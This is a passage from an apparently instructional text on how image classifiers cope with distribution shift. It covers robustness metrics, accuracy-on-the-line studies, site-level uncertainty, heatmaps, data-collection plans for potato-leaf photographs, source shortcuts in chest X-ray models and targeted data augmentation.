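An intervention can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. Suppose an intervention reduces a model's ID accuracy from 80% to 60% and its OOD accuracy from 59.5% to 50%. The baseline OOD accuracy for a model with 60% ID accuracy is 35.6%, so effective robustness rises from zero to 14.4 points, but relative robustness is −9.5 points. Taori and colleagues found this pattern in models trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures. They tested each model on the frame it classified worst among those near each chosen frame of a video. Average effective robustness was 6.7 points, while average relative robustness, measured on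 ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points.

An intervention can also improve relative robustness without improving effective robustness. If better training raises ID accuracy from 80% to 90%, the line predicts that OOD accuracy will rise from 59.5% to 76.8%. Relative robustness is then 17.3 points and effective robustness is zero. Taori and colleagues want a robustness intervention to score above zero on both measures. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to models trained on few images. The 17.3-point gain is useful to someone using the model either way, but effective robustness helps explain it by showing whether the intervention did more than ordinary improvements in accuracy would.

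### How closely OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones that defined the baseline. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in much the same way as the original, the baseline accounted for nearly all the variation among standard models. Most robustness techniques, many of them aimed at artificial noise or blur, gave no effective robustness on unedited pictures. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, but their gains were small. Three of the best had effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points on shifts between datasets, while another model trained on 300 million extra pictures was slightly below the baseline.

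Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to other tasks and more than 3,000 trained models. They used the probit transform, which has nearly the same shape as the logit. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. (For iWildCam, they used macro-F1 instead of accuracy.)

| Training pictures | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar pictures | 0.997 |
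| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.40 |

Models trained on 1,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images stayed on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as models trained on all 50,000, and the satellite models behaved the same way when trained on less data. For these shifts, scarcity lowered OOD accuracy only as much as the drop in ID accuracy would predict. But neither shift was designed to break a shortcut, so scarcity could still do extra harm when a shortcut is present.

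A simple model shows how a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a picture's features be $y\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has ID accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (s\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. Suppose that in deployment $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \delta$ and the noise grows by a factor $\gamma$. Then

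$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\theta^\top\delta}{\gamma s\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term depends on whether the shift $\delta$ points in a direction that the classifier uses. If $\delta$ has a fixed length and a random direction in $d$ dimensions, this term is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with many features every classifier lies close to the line.

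A shortcut violates the assumption that $\delta$ points in a random direction. When the link between background and label reverses, $\delta$ points along the background feature, which has a large weight in $\theta$ after training. Models that rely more on the background then fall further below the line.

The derivation also requires the noise to keep the same pattern. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. Noise that was independent across pixels gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images gave 0.93.

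### Hospitals and other exceptions

On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Effective robustness is not very informative here because the baseline is so uncertain. Averaging each model over ten training runs left $R^2$ almost unchanged at 0.39, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter.

The test set may explain part of it. Camelyon17 has hundreds of thousands of patches, but they come from only 50 slides, ten of them from the test hospital. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model may get most of them right or most of them wrong. Miller and colleagues imitated this similarity by making test sets of 10,000 pictures from edited copies of a smaller number of originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or more. Repeating pictures in the training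 set had much less effect.

When models rely on shortcuts, the one with the better ID score can do worse after a shift. In the earlier leaf example, the classifier that followed the background had a better ID score than one that used the leaf itself and was usually right, but it did far worse when the link between background and label reversed.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty that made each one rely on different features. These classifiers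 covered a wider range and made the trade-off obvious. Four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, also showed an inverse relation to some extent.

Their explanation of why earlier studies missed the pattern is persuasive. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and combined all ten networks, the points formed a vertical band instead of downward slopes. A study that keeps only the models with the best ID scores can't detect a trade-off either. But the clearest results don't show how often developers would meet the problem, because they come from classifiers deliberately trained to be unusual. Other methods have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit.

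Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, produced the same trade-off by instead penalising their network for features associated with a particular hospital. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell on new pictures from the training hospitals and rose at the held-out one. They chose the final strength after looking at the held-out hospital's results, so that hospital no longer counted as new. They say that the final result therefore describes the trade-off and isn't a fair test of the method.

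### When to trust the line

Later work suggests that the close linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy is partly due to the choice of test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts. Under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, yet they do on most leading benchmarks. A close fit on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that models avoid shortcuts, because the shortcuts that matter may still work on the shifted test set.

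Pooling pictures that behave differently can also create a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets in which higher ID accuracy predicts lower OOD accuracy (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). The pictures in these subsets shared recognisable features, and some subsets contained more than half of the test set. This is stronger evidence than finding a few such pictures, which a search would probably do in any large set.

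*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that label noise combined with nuisance features can also make the correlation negative. A network may memorise a mislabelled picture through irrelevant details, which then cause errors on other images.

A developer can use unlabelled pictures from deployment to check whether ID and OOD accuracy follow a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on ID pictures and on OOD pictures. If the two rates of agreement follow a straight line, the accuracies should follow one too, with the same slope and intercept. But this check may fail where developers most need it, on datasets whose groups have a strong spurious correlation between label and attribute. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of predicting OOD performance and found that they failed on such datasets.

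The line is most reliable when the new collection was made in much the same way as the old one. It is a poor guide when the shift changes something the model relies on, as a move from a laboratory to a farm may do. Mooraj and colleagues trained ResNet-50, CLIP and Qwen only on laboratory pictures. ResNet-50 did best on such pictures, followed by CLIP and then Qwen, but the order reversed in the field. Choosing by laboratory score would therefore have picked the worst of the three for the field, though three models with different pretraining can't establish a trend.

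### Few test sites and many pictures

A large number of test pictures can give a false impression of precision. Suppose a test covers $J$ sites with $n$ pictures each, the model's true accuracy varies between sites with standard deviation $s_b$, and its average accuracy is $p$. If the sites are a random sample and the pictures within each site are independent, the standard error of the average is approximately

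$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{J} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Jn}}.$$

More pictures per site reduce only the second term. With five sites and a between-site standard deviation of 10 points, the first term alone gives a standard error of $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ points. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for a model with an average accuracy of 80%.

| Pictures per site | 5 sites | 20 sites | 50 sites |
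|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Testing on 20 pictures from each of 20 sites, 400 in all, gives a more precise estimate of average performance across sites than testing on 50,000 pictures from five sites. With five sites, a 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the average, because the developer also has to estimate the variation between sites from five numbers. Camelyon17's out-of-distribution test images come from a single hospital, so they can't be used to estimate that variation.

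Comparing two models at the same sites is easier, because a site that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The precision of the comparison depends on how much the difference between the models varies from site to site. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across five sites, the standard error of its mean is 1.3 points.

Resampling by site, also called a cluster bootstrap, estimates this uncertainty without a formula. The developer draws as many sites as there are in the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the pictures from each site drawn. The developer then recalculates the score, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

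Fergus used this method to compare two versions of his British classifier with DeepFaune, a European one. DeepFaune was 2.6 points more accurate than the first version and 0.5 points more accurate than the second, whose thresholds he had retuned. The evidence for both gaps depends on what he treats as independent.

| Unit treated as independent | $p$-value, 2.6-point gap | $p$-value, 0.5-point gap |
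|---|---|---|
| Picture | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Sequence | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Contributor | 0.08 | 0.70 |

Resampling contributors gave the larger gap a 95% interval of −0.2 to 4.6 points. On the 1,850 pictures from contributors with no copies in the archive, the first British version was 0.5 points ahead, with an interval of −1.9 to 4.5. A contributor only approximates a site. Fergus also had to treat each sequence without a recorded contributor as its own unit, which may make the intervals too narrow.

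Resampling can't make up for a shortage of sites. Five sites allow only 126 distinct resamples, and the resulting standard error tends to be about a tenth too small. With so few sites, listing the accuracy at each one is more informative than giving an interval.

### Heatmaps of model attention

A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from the network's last grid of features. It weights each feature by how strongly a small change in it would alter the class score, adds up the weighted features at every position and keeps the positive values. Developers often use these maps to check whether a network responds to the lesion or the soil.

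Heatmaps need neither group labels nor pictures from a second site. If they repeatedly highlight the same corner, a developer may notice a date stamp or label there that nobody thought to record as a nuisance attribute. The accuracy scores above can't suggest a new attribute in this way.

A map that highlights the leaf is weaker evidence, because it shows where a cue is but not what it is. The heat can still fall on the leaf when a network relies on capture bias, such as the blue tint in the earlier late-blight example. Heat over the leaf may also include information from the background, because by the last layer of a deep network, the features at one position can draw on most of the picture.

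Different methods can also give different results for the same model. In the earlier toy model, $u$ is the weight on the background's brightness $b$, which equals $b_0$ in every training picture. A map based on the slope of the score gives the background a value of $u$, which correctly indicates that a new background could change the answer. Other methods compare each picture with a reference picture. If the reference is the average training picture, the background's contribution is $u(b - b_0)$, which is zero on every training picture however large $u$ is, so the map doesn't reveal the problem until the model is used on the farm.

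Some researchers also train networks using the heatmaps. Singh and colleagues include one such method, RobustViT, which adjusts a network so that its heatmaps match an automatically generated outline of the object, while maintaining its accuracy. This could help if the heatmaps reflect what the network relies on. But a network trained this way will tend to produce heat on the object whether or not it has stopped using the background, so its heatmaps are no longer independent evidence of what it relies on.

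Changing the suspected cue is a more direct test than a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the soil, a developer can replace the soil in a few hundred pictures and count how many of the model's answers change. Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds this way, by swapping them. The same approach works for a tint that a heatmap can't separate from the leaf.

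## Collecting more varied training images

A developer who can still take pictures can fill empty groups, which reweighting cannot do. The most useful new pictures change a nuisance attribute and keep the label. Another photograph of a blighted leaf on grey paper adds little, but photographs of a blighted leaf and a healthy leaf from the same farm discourage the model from using that farm's background to predict the label.

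### What variety adds

In the earlier toy model, training shrinks the weight on the background's brightness only if that brightness varies among leaves with the same label. Real backgrounds differ in more than brightness, so suppose that $D$ numbers describe a background, each with its own weight, and that every picture from one site has the same background. The differences between $E$ sites then cover at most $E - 1$ directions. Training doesn't shrink a set of weights at right angles to all of these directions, because it adds the same amount to every training score. With $D = 50$ and ten sites, at least 41 directions stay unconstrained, and a new farm can differ in any of them. Adding a site removes at most one of these directions, while adding 10,000 pictures from the old sites removes none. The count overstates the problem, because scenery also varies within a site and most sites differ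 in a few common ways. But it suggests why ten camera locations still left a gap in the experiment by Beery and colleagues.

Each nuisance attribute $a$ must also have the same distribution in every class, so that $p(a \mid y) = p(a)$. Photographing healthy leaves on ten farms and diseased leaves on ten others would let a model use the farm as a shortcut for predicting disease.

### A collection plan

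Design of experiments is the branch of statistics about how to collect data so that unwanted factors don't distort a comparison. Its main rule is to list the factors that could affect the data, then control or randomise each one. Noyan recommends following this rule before taking any pictures.

Varying a factor in equal proportions within every class is better for robustness than holding it constant, because the model trains on more than one value. Randomising suits factors that are hard to balance, such as the choice of leaf or its background. It works well with hundreds of leaves but less well with a handful of farms, where one class can easily get most of the sunny visits by chance.

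Suppose a team has 2,400 units of money to photograph healthy and diseased potato leaves. Each labelled picture costs 1 unit and each farm visit costs 40, so a team that visits $E$ farms can take $2400/E - 40$ pictures at each.

| Farms | Pictures per farm | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 560 | 2,240 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 |

Choosing 20 farms over four gives up 29% of the pictures and brings in five times as many sites. The team could then divide the 80 pictures at each farm like this:

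| Label | Phone A, sun | Phone A, shade | Phone B, sun | Phone B, shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Diseased | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every picture shows a different leaf. The team photographs healthy and diseased leaves in random order, so that changes in light during a visit aren't correlated with the label, and chooses the camera angle at random. It records the farm, phone, light, date and photographer for each picture. If it keeps five farms for testing, 1,200 training pictures remain, and the farm, phone and light don't predict the label in them.

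Test farms need fewer pictures each. Under the earlier formula for the standard error, the number per farm that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed cost is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{site}}}{c_{\text{picture}}}},$$

where $p$ is the model's average accuracy, $s_b$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between sites, and the $c$'s are the costs of a visit and a picture. With 80% accuracy and a spread of 10 points, $n^*$ is about 25. Five test farms with 80 pictures each cost 600 units and give a standard error of 4.9 points. Nine farms with 24 pictures each cost 576 units and give 4.3.

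A farm without any blight can supply only healthy leaves, and adding those to the training set would link that farm's soil to the healthy label. The team could return later in the season, or use the farm only to test for false alarms. If the team photographs healthy leaves in June and diseased ones in August, the two classes will also differ in age and light, which the model could use as a shortcut. Photographing both classes on the same visit would help avoid this.

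The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two more attributes with two values each would turn the eight cells into 32, leaving an average of 2.5 pictures in each. The team can vary some attributes between farms instead of within each one, for example by using only one phone at each farm, as long as every value stays equally common in both classes.

### Separating variety from size

Varied datasets are usually also large, so it is hard to tell which property makes a model robust. CLIP, for example, lost about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. But it trained on 400 million images from different sources and learned from captions instead of class labels. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

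To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on this text and others on the usual labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

They then switched to about 15 million pictures from a different Flickr collection, YFCC. A CLIP model trained on these pictures and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. A second network learned its features from the pictures alone and was then trained on crude labels, which the researchers made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had more effective robustness than ImageNet models. The dataset's size was unlikely to be the cause, since Taori's and Miller's groups had found that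 training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments strongly support the distribution as the main source, but the evidence that its diversity is the reason is weaker because they didn't measure diversity. YFCC pictures may simply look more like the shifted test sets than ImageNet pictures do. Whether a model keeps this benefit after fine-tuning on a small dataset is a separate question.

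In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared training sets of different sizes and sources. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and their average accuracy on four shifted test sets.

| Training pictures | Approximate number | ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
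| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Mixed sources, the 100 classes | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The mixed set, which added three other collections to ImageNet, beat a set ten times its size by 11.7 points under distribution shift. Its in-distribution accuracy was lower, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because every picture in the mixed set showed one of the 100 tested classes. The 1,000-class set spread the same number of pictures over ten times as many classes. Feuer and colleagues say that adding data is the most reliable way to improve robustness.

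*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) trained robot controllers partly on still pictures of scenes, with several versions of each scene that differed in camera position, lighting or clutter. With ten versions per scene, the success rate from new camera angles rose from 27% to 43% as the number of environments grew from 100 to 10,000. With 10,000 environments, it rose from 38% to 48% as the number of versions per scene grew from 5 to 20.

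Doubling the number of environments gained about 2.4 points on average, while doubling the number of versions gained 5. Both doubled the number of pictures, so dataset size alone wouldn't produce that difference. This suggests that new views of the same scene are especially useful against new camera angles. The training method rewarded the controller for treating different views of a scene alike, so ordinary training might gain less from new views.

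### An experiment with the amount of data held fixed

*BhopalMLS* (Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani, 2027) separated the two properties more cleanly, but it used LiDAR scans instead of photographs. LiDAR uses laser pulses to record a scene as a 3D cloud of points. The scans cover about 10 km of streets in Bhopal, India. The models assign each point to one of 12 classes, such as "vehicle" or "building", and most classes include several subtypes. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of points the model correctly assigns to that class by the number that either the model or the true labels assign to it, then averages the results over all classes.

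Four training subsets each contained about a quarter of the labelled points. The table shows how much lower the model's average score on three other datasets, from India, Toronto and France, was when it was trained on each subset instead of the full training set.

| Training subset | Loss, Utonia model | Loss, Concerto model |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 4.05 | 0.22 |
| Regular streets only | 3.06 | 0.24 |
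| Most common subtype of each class | 17.00 | 13.57 |
| The same, but with cars as the vehicles | 9.53 | 7.66 |

The 17.00 and the 4.05 are not directly comparable, because the single-subtype subset had also lost three quarters of its labelled points. At equal size, removing the variety lowered Utonia's score by 12.95 points and Concerto's by 13.35, still far more than shrinking the dataset did.

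Much of this loss depended on which subtype remained. The most common vehicle in Bhopal is the two-wheeler, while cars dominate the other datasets. Keeping cars instead recovered 58% of Utonia's 12.95-point loss and 44% of Concerto's 13.35-point loss, with less than half as many labelled vehicle points. Chauhan and colleagues therefore mainly credit coverage, meaning that the training set includes the subtypes in the test sets. Collectors who don't know which subtypes will appear in deployment can't target them, and variety is valuable partly because it makes coverage more likely.

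For leaf photographs, the nearest equivalent is a "diseased" class that includes early and late lesions, not just the most common stage. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about backgrounds. Keeping only regular streets reduced performance no more than having less data would, but every scan came from one district and one scanner, so the full dataset had little variety in location to remove and none in equipment. LiDAR also avoids most of the lighting effects that cause capture bias in photographs.

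### How many pictures each site needs

Spreading a budget over more sites leaves fewer pictures for each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a minimum. With $E$ training domains (here, sites) and an average of $N$ examples in each, let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average training loss above that of the best possible classifier for each domain. The proposed bound is

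$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{\chi}{EN}} + \frac{\kappa d}{mN}, \qquad \text{which leads to} \qquad N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\varepsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa d}{\varepsilon m}.$$

$d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is, and $m$ is larger when fewer examples are ambiguous. $\chi$ depends on the largest possible loss and the required confidence, and $\kappa$ is treated as a constant. The result assumes two labels, a bounded loss, a finite $d$, independent examples and a limit on ambiguous examples.

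Adding domains shrinks only the first term of the minimum. With the values in Zheng's example and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimum is about $921/E + 50$. Zheng drops a positive term to simplify the formula, so this minimum is too low to bring the bound itself down to 0.1. The table gives both this minimum and the larger one needed to do so.

| Domains | Zheng's minimum per domain | Needed for a bound of 0.1 | Total at that number |
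|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,941 | 1,941 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 | 9,100 |

These numbers aren't targets for collecting images, because the example sets $\kappa d = 1$, while a neural network's VC dimension is very large. The proof also has a gap. One step assumes that a single classifier does at least as well on the training data as separate classifiers fitted to each domain, which is true only if one classifier is best in every domain. In that case the team could pool the pictures from all its sites, and under standard theory, no site would need a minimum number of pictures.

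The bound also concerns loss on the training domains. Zheng's bound for new domains adds a term for how much they differ from the training domains, and taking more pictures in the same places can't reduce that term. Zheng reports no experiments. The potato team's need to fill all eight cells at every farm is a more practical reason for a minimum.

### When another source makes a model worse

Adding a new source of images can create a shortcut if it covers only some classes. Noyan gives the example of a dataset Ferentinos built in 2018 by extending PlantVillage to 58 classes. Of these, 28 (48%) came only from laboratories, 18 (31%) only from fields and 12 (21%) from both. A network that recognises a field background can rule out the 28 laboratory-only classes from the background alone. This helps on held-out images from the same dataset, where Ferentinos reported 99.53% accuracy. But a farmer's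 photograph of one of those 28 classes would also have a field background, so the shortcut would rule out the correct class.

The early COVID-19 detectors had an even simpler version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set, with 408 positive chest X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their network did well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. When they swapped the left/right body markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimates shifted toward the label of the image each marker came from. Reweighting can't fix such a dataset, because two of the four combinations of label and source contain no images.

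Choosing similar sources wasn't enough either. DeGrave and colleagues' second training set took both classes from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from a wider group of hospitals at a different time. Networks trained on it also did well on internal test images and poorly on external ones. The researchers warn that even the external scores may be too high, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets.

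Adding images from a new source can lower a model's accuracy on some groups, even when the source supplies every class. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second and tested on both. They repeated this for every ordered pair of four datasets and each of nine labels, giving 108 settings. Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings (43%), although it made the training set more like the test set. When they kept the total number of images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

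They attribute this to diseases being more common in some hospitals than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.82% of the pictures in one dataset and 1.31% in another. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on pictures where guessing from the hospital would give the right label and fell on the others, as expected if the network used the hospital as a shortcut. Part of the harm may simply come from adding a hospital with little disease, which makes a network less likely to predict disease at any hospital. Harm was indeed more common when the added dataset had a lower share of disease.

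The effect of adding a second dataset also depended on the task. It nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to recognise, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder. Discarding pictures until the disease was equally common in both datasets often helped, but Compton and colleagues found cases where training on the balanced set worked worse than training on either one dataset or both combined. When Mooraj and colleagues added laboratory pictures to field pictures of crops, ResNet-50's score on field pictures also fell slightly.

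### Checking for source shortcuts before training

The easiest check is a table that counts the pictures of each class by site, camera and date. It would reveal the 46 classes in Ferentinos's data that were each photographed in only one setting. For a task with two labels and two sources, the odds ratio summarises the table in one number. It is 1 when source and label are unrelated, and 5.5 in the pneumonia example.

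Counting works only for attributes that somebody recorded. To look for unrecorded ones, a developer can train a small classifier on information that should not predict the class, such as Noyan's eight border pixels or the size of the image file. If the classifier scores higher than always guessing the largest class, the capture conditions probably differ between classes. The test pictures should come from different leaves and visits than the training pictures.

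Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a check for shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast, which affect the whole image. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from one hospital, split them at random and changed the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart, which it could only do by using sharpness, since neither half contained disease. They trained another network for contrast in the same way. Before using the networks, they confirmed that each one failed to separate the classes in a carefully collected COVID-19 dataset and succeeded when they added the shortcut it was trained to detect.

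The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81, though neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical teams, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

The trained classifiers' results matched the warning. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. One trained on the carefully collected dataset, with both classes from the same hospitals and months, scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections. COVIDx may have contained other shortcuts, so sharpness and contrast may not explain the whole difference.

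Synthetic images can also act as a separate source. The contrast detective almost perfectly separated real X-rays from realistic synthetic ones, with an AUC of 0.05. (An AUC near 0 separates the two kinds as well as an AUC near 1, but ranks them in reverse order.) A developer who adds synthetic images to a rare class but leaves the common class real could therefore create the same problem as Ferentinos's mix of field and laboratory images.

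Passing these checks rules out only the cues they test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large X-ray collection and suggests which pictures a person should inspect. This may reveal cues nobody thought to list. The potato team should run its own checks after photographing the first two or three farms, while it can still change how it takes the remaining pictures.

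## Data augmentation

Developers who can't take more pictures can use data augmentation, which means training the model on altered copies of the pictures they have. They might mirror a picture, recolour it or replace its background, and each copy keeps the original's label. To remedy distribution shift, the alterations must leave the label correct and resemble variations that the model will encounter in deployment.

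### How an alteration helps or harms

In the earlier toy model, $w$ was the weight on the lesions ($x_{\text{core}}$) and $u$ was the weight on the background's brightness ($b$). Suppose an augmentation adds random noise with mean zero and variance $v$ to $b$. With a squared loss, this raises the average loss by exactly $u^2 v$, so training shrinks $u$ and the model relies less on the background. If the noise is added to $x_{\text{core}}$ instead, the loss rises by $w^2 v$ and training shrinks the weight on the lesions.

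Colour changes can erase a real symptom. On the standard colour wheel, yellow lies at 60° and green at 120°, so a random hue shift of up to 60° can turn a yellowing leaf green while its label remains "diseased". A network trained on many such copies learns to ignore yellowing. Mirroring the leaf keeps the label correct but does little to prepare a model trained on research-station images for the farm, because the direction leaves point doesn't differ between the two.

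A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the lesions and the background each give a reading equal to the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus independent noise, with variance 0.5 for the lesions and 1 for the background. The best linear classifier weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance, so the lesions get twice the weight of the background. The table shows what happens when augmentation adds noise of variance 1.5 to one of the readings during training only.

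| Cue altered in training | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 72% |
| Background | 95% | 86% |
| Lesions | 92% | 32% |

Altering the lesions makes the model rely twice as much on the background as on the lesions, so it fails badly when the link between background and label reverses. Its accuracy on held-out images falls by only four points, a drop that a developer could easily accept in the belief that the model had become more robust.

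### Generic transforms

The most common augmentations don't require knowledge of the task, masks or extra images. Developers randomly crop and flip each image, and often add a ready-made method such as RandAugment or AugMix. RandAugment randomly picks one or more operations from a fixed list, including rotation and changes of colour and contrast, and applies them in turn at a chosen strength. AugMix applies several short random chains of operations to copies of an image, averages the results with random weights and blends that average with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and its altered versions.

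Two other methods combine images. MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by the area each image covers.

Even simple transforms can change the correct label. A random crop may leave out the only lesion on a leaf. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, which matters if the task is to detect a heart on the wrong side.

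Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, added RandAugment to ordinary training on several datasets. Accuracy on images from a new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 70.8% to 82.0%, although repeated runs varied by about seven points. Macro-F1 on images from new cameras in iWildCam rose only from 32.0 to 32.2, and accuracy in the worst region of a satellite dataset stayed at 34.8%. This is probably because RandAugment changes colour, which varies between hospitals' slides, but not the scenery that varies between camera sites.

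### Choosing what to alter

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, offer a rule for choosing how to alter images, based on sorting an image's features by whether they vary between sites and whether they help predict the label at every site. The table shows this sorting for camera traps.

| | Similar at every site | Varies between sites |
|---|---|---|
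| Predicts the label everywhere | The animal's appearance | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Does not | Which way the animal faces | The exact position of trees and rocks |

In their terms, generic transforms mainly change the features in the bottom left cell. Methods that try to make a model ignore the site altogether change the features in both right cells. A targeted augmentation changes only those in the bottom right cell, so it alters the incidental scenery but keeps the habitat.

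Their augmentation for iWildCam, Copy-Paste, follows these steps:

1. Take a training picture of an animal and a mask that marks which pixels belong to it.
2. List the empty frames from all training cameras that have recorded the same species.
3. Choose one of these frames at random and paste the animal onto it.
4. Train on the result with the original species label.

If the original picture is empty or the list has no frames, the algorithm leaves the picture unchanged. The training set suits this method because 48,021 of its 129,809 pictures are empty. The masks came with the dataset, whose makers had used one network to draw a box around each animal and another to trace the animal's outline inside it.

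Pasting animals only onto frames from cameras that have recorded their species preserves information about habitat. Without this restriction, an elephant photographed in Kenya could be pasted into a Guatemalan forest, where no wild elephants live. Animals in camera-trap pictures are often blurred, distant or half hidden, so habitat helps to narrow down the species. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto empty frames from any camera, macro-F1 at new cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7; with the restriction, it rose to 36.5. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the background, and the restriction added 1.8 points. Restricting the paste to frames from the same country instead gave 36.7, which supports the view that the camera restriction works by preserving habitat.

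If a rare species appears at only one training camera, the rule gives all its pasted copies that camera's scenery too, so the model can still use the scenery as a shortcut. The algorithm also doesn't match the lighting, so it can paste an animal photographed by day onto a night scene. Mask errors can cut off an ear or a tail that identifies the species.

Leaf photographs also need masks. If a mask misses discoloured tissue, as Molhi and colleagues' masks could, the image keeps its disease label after the symptom has been removed. Capture bias also remains, because pasting doesn't change the leaf itself.

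### Changing the dye and keeping the cells

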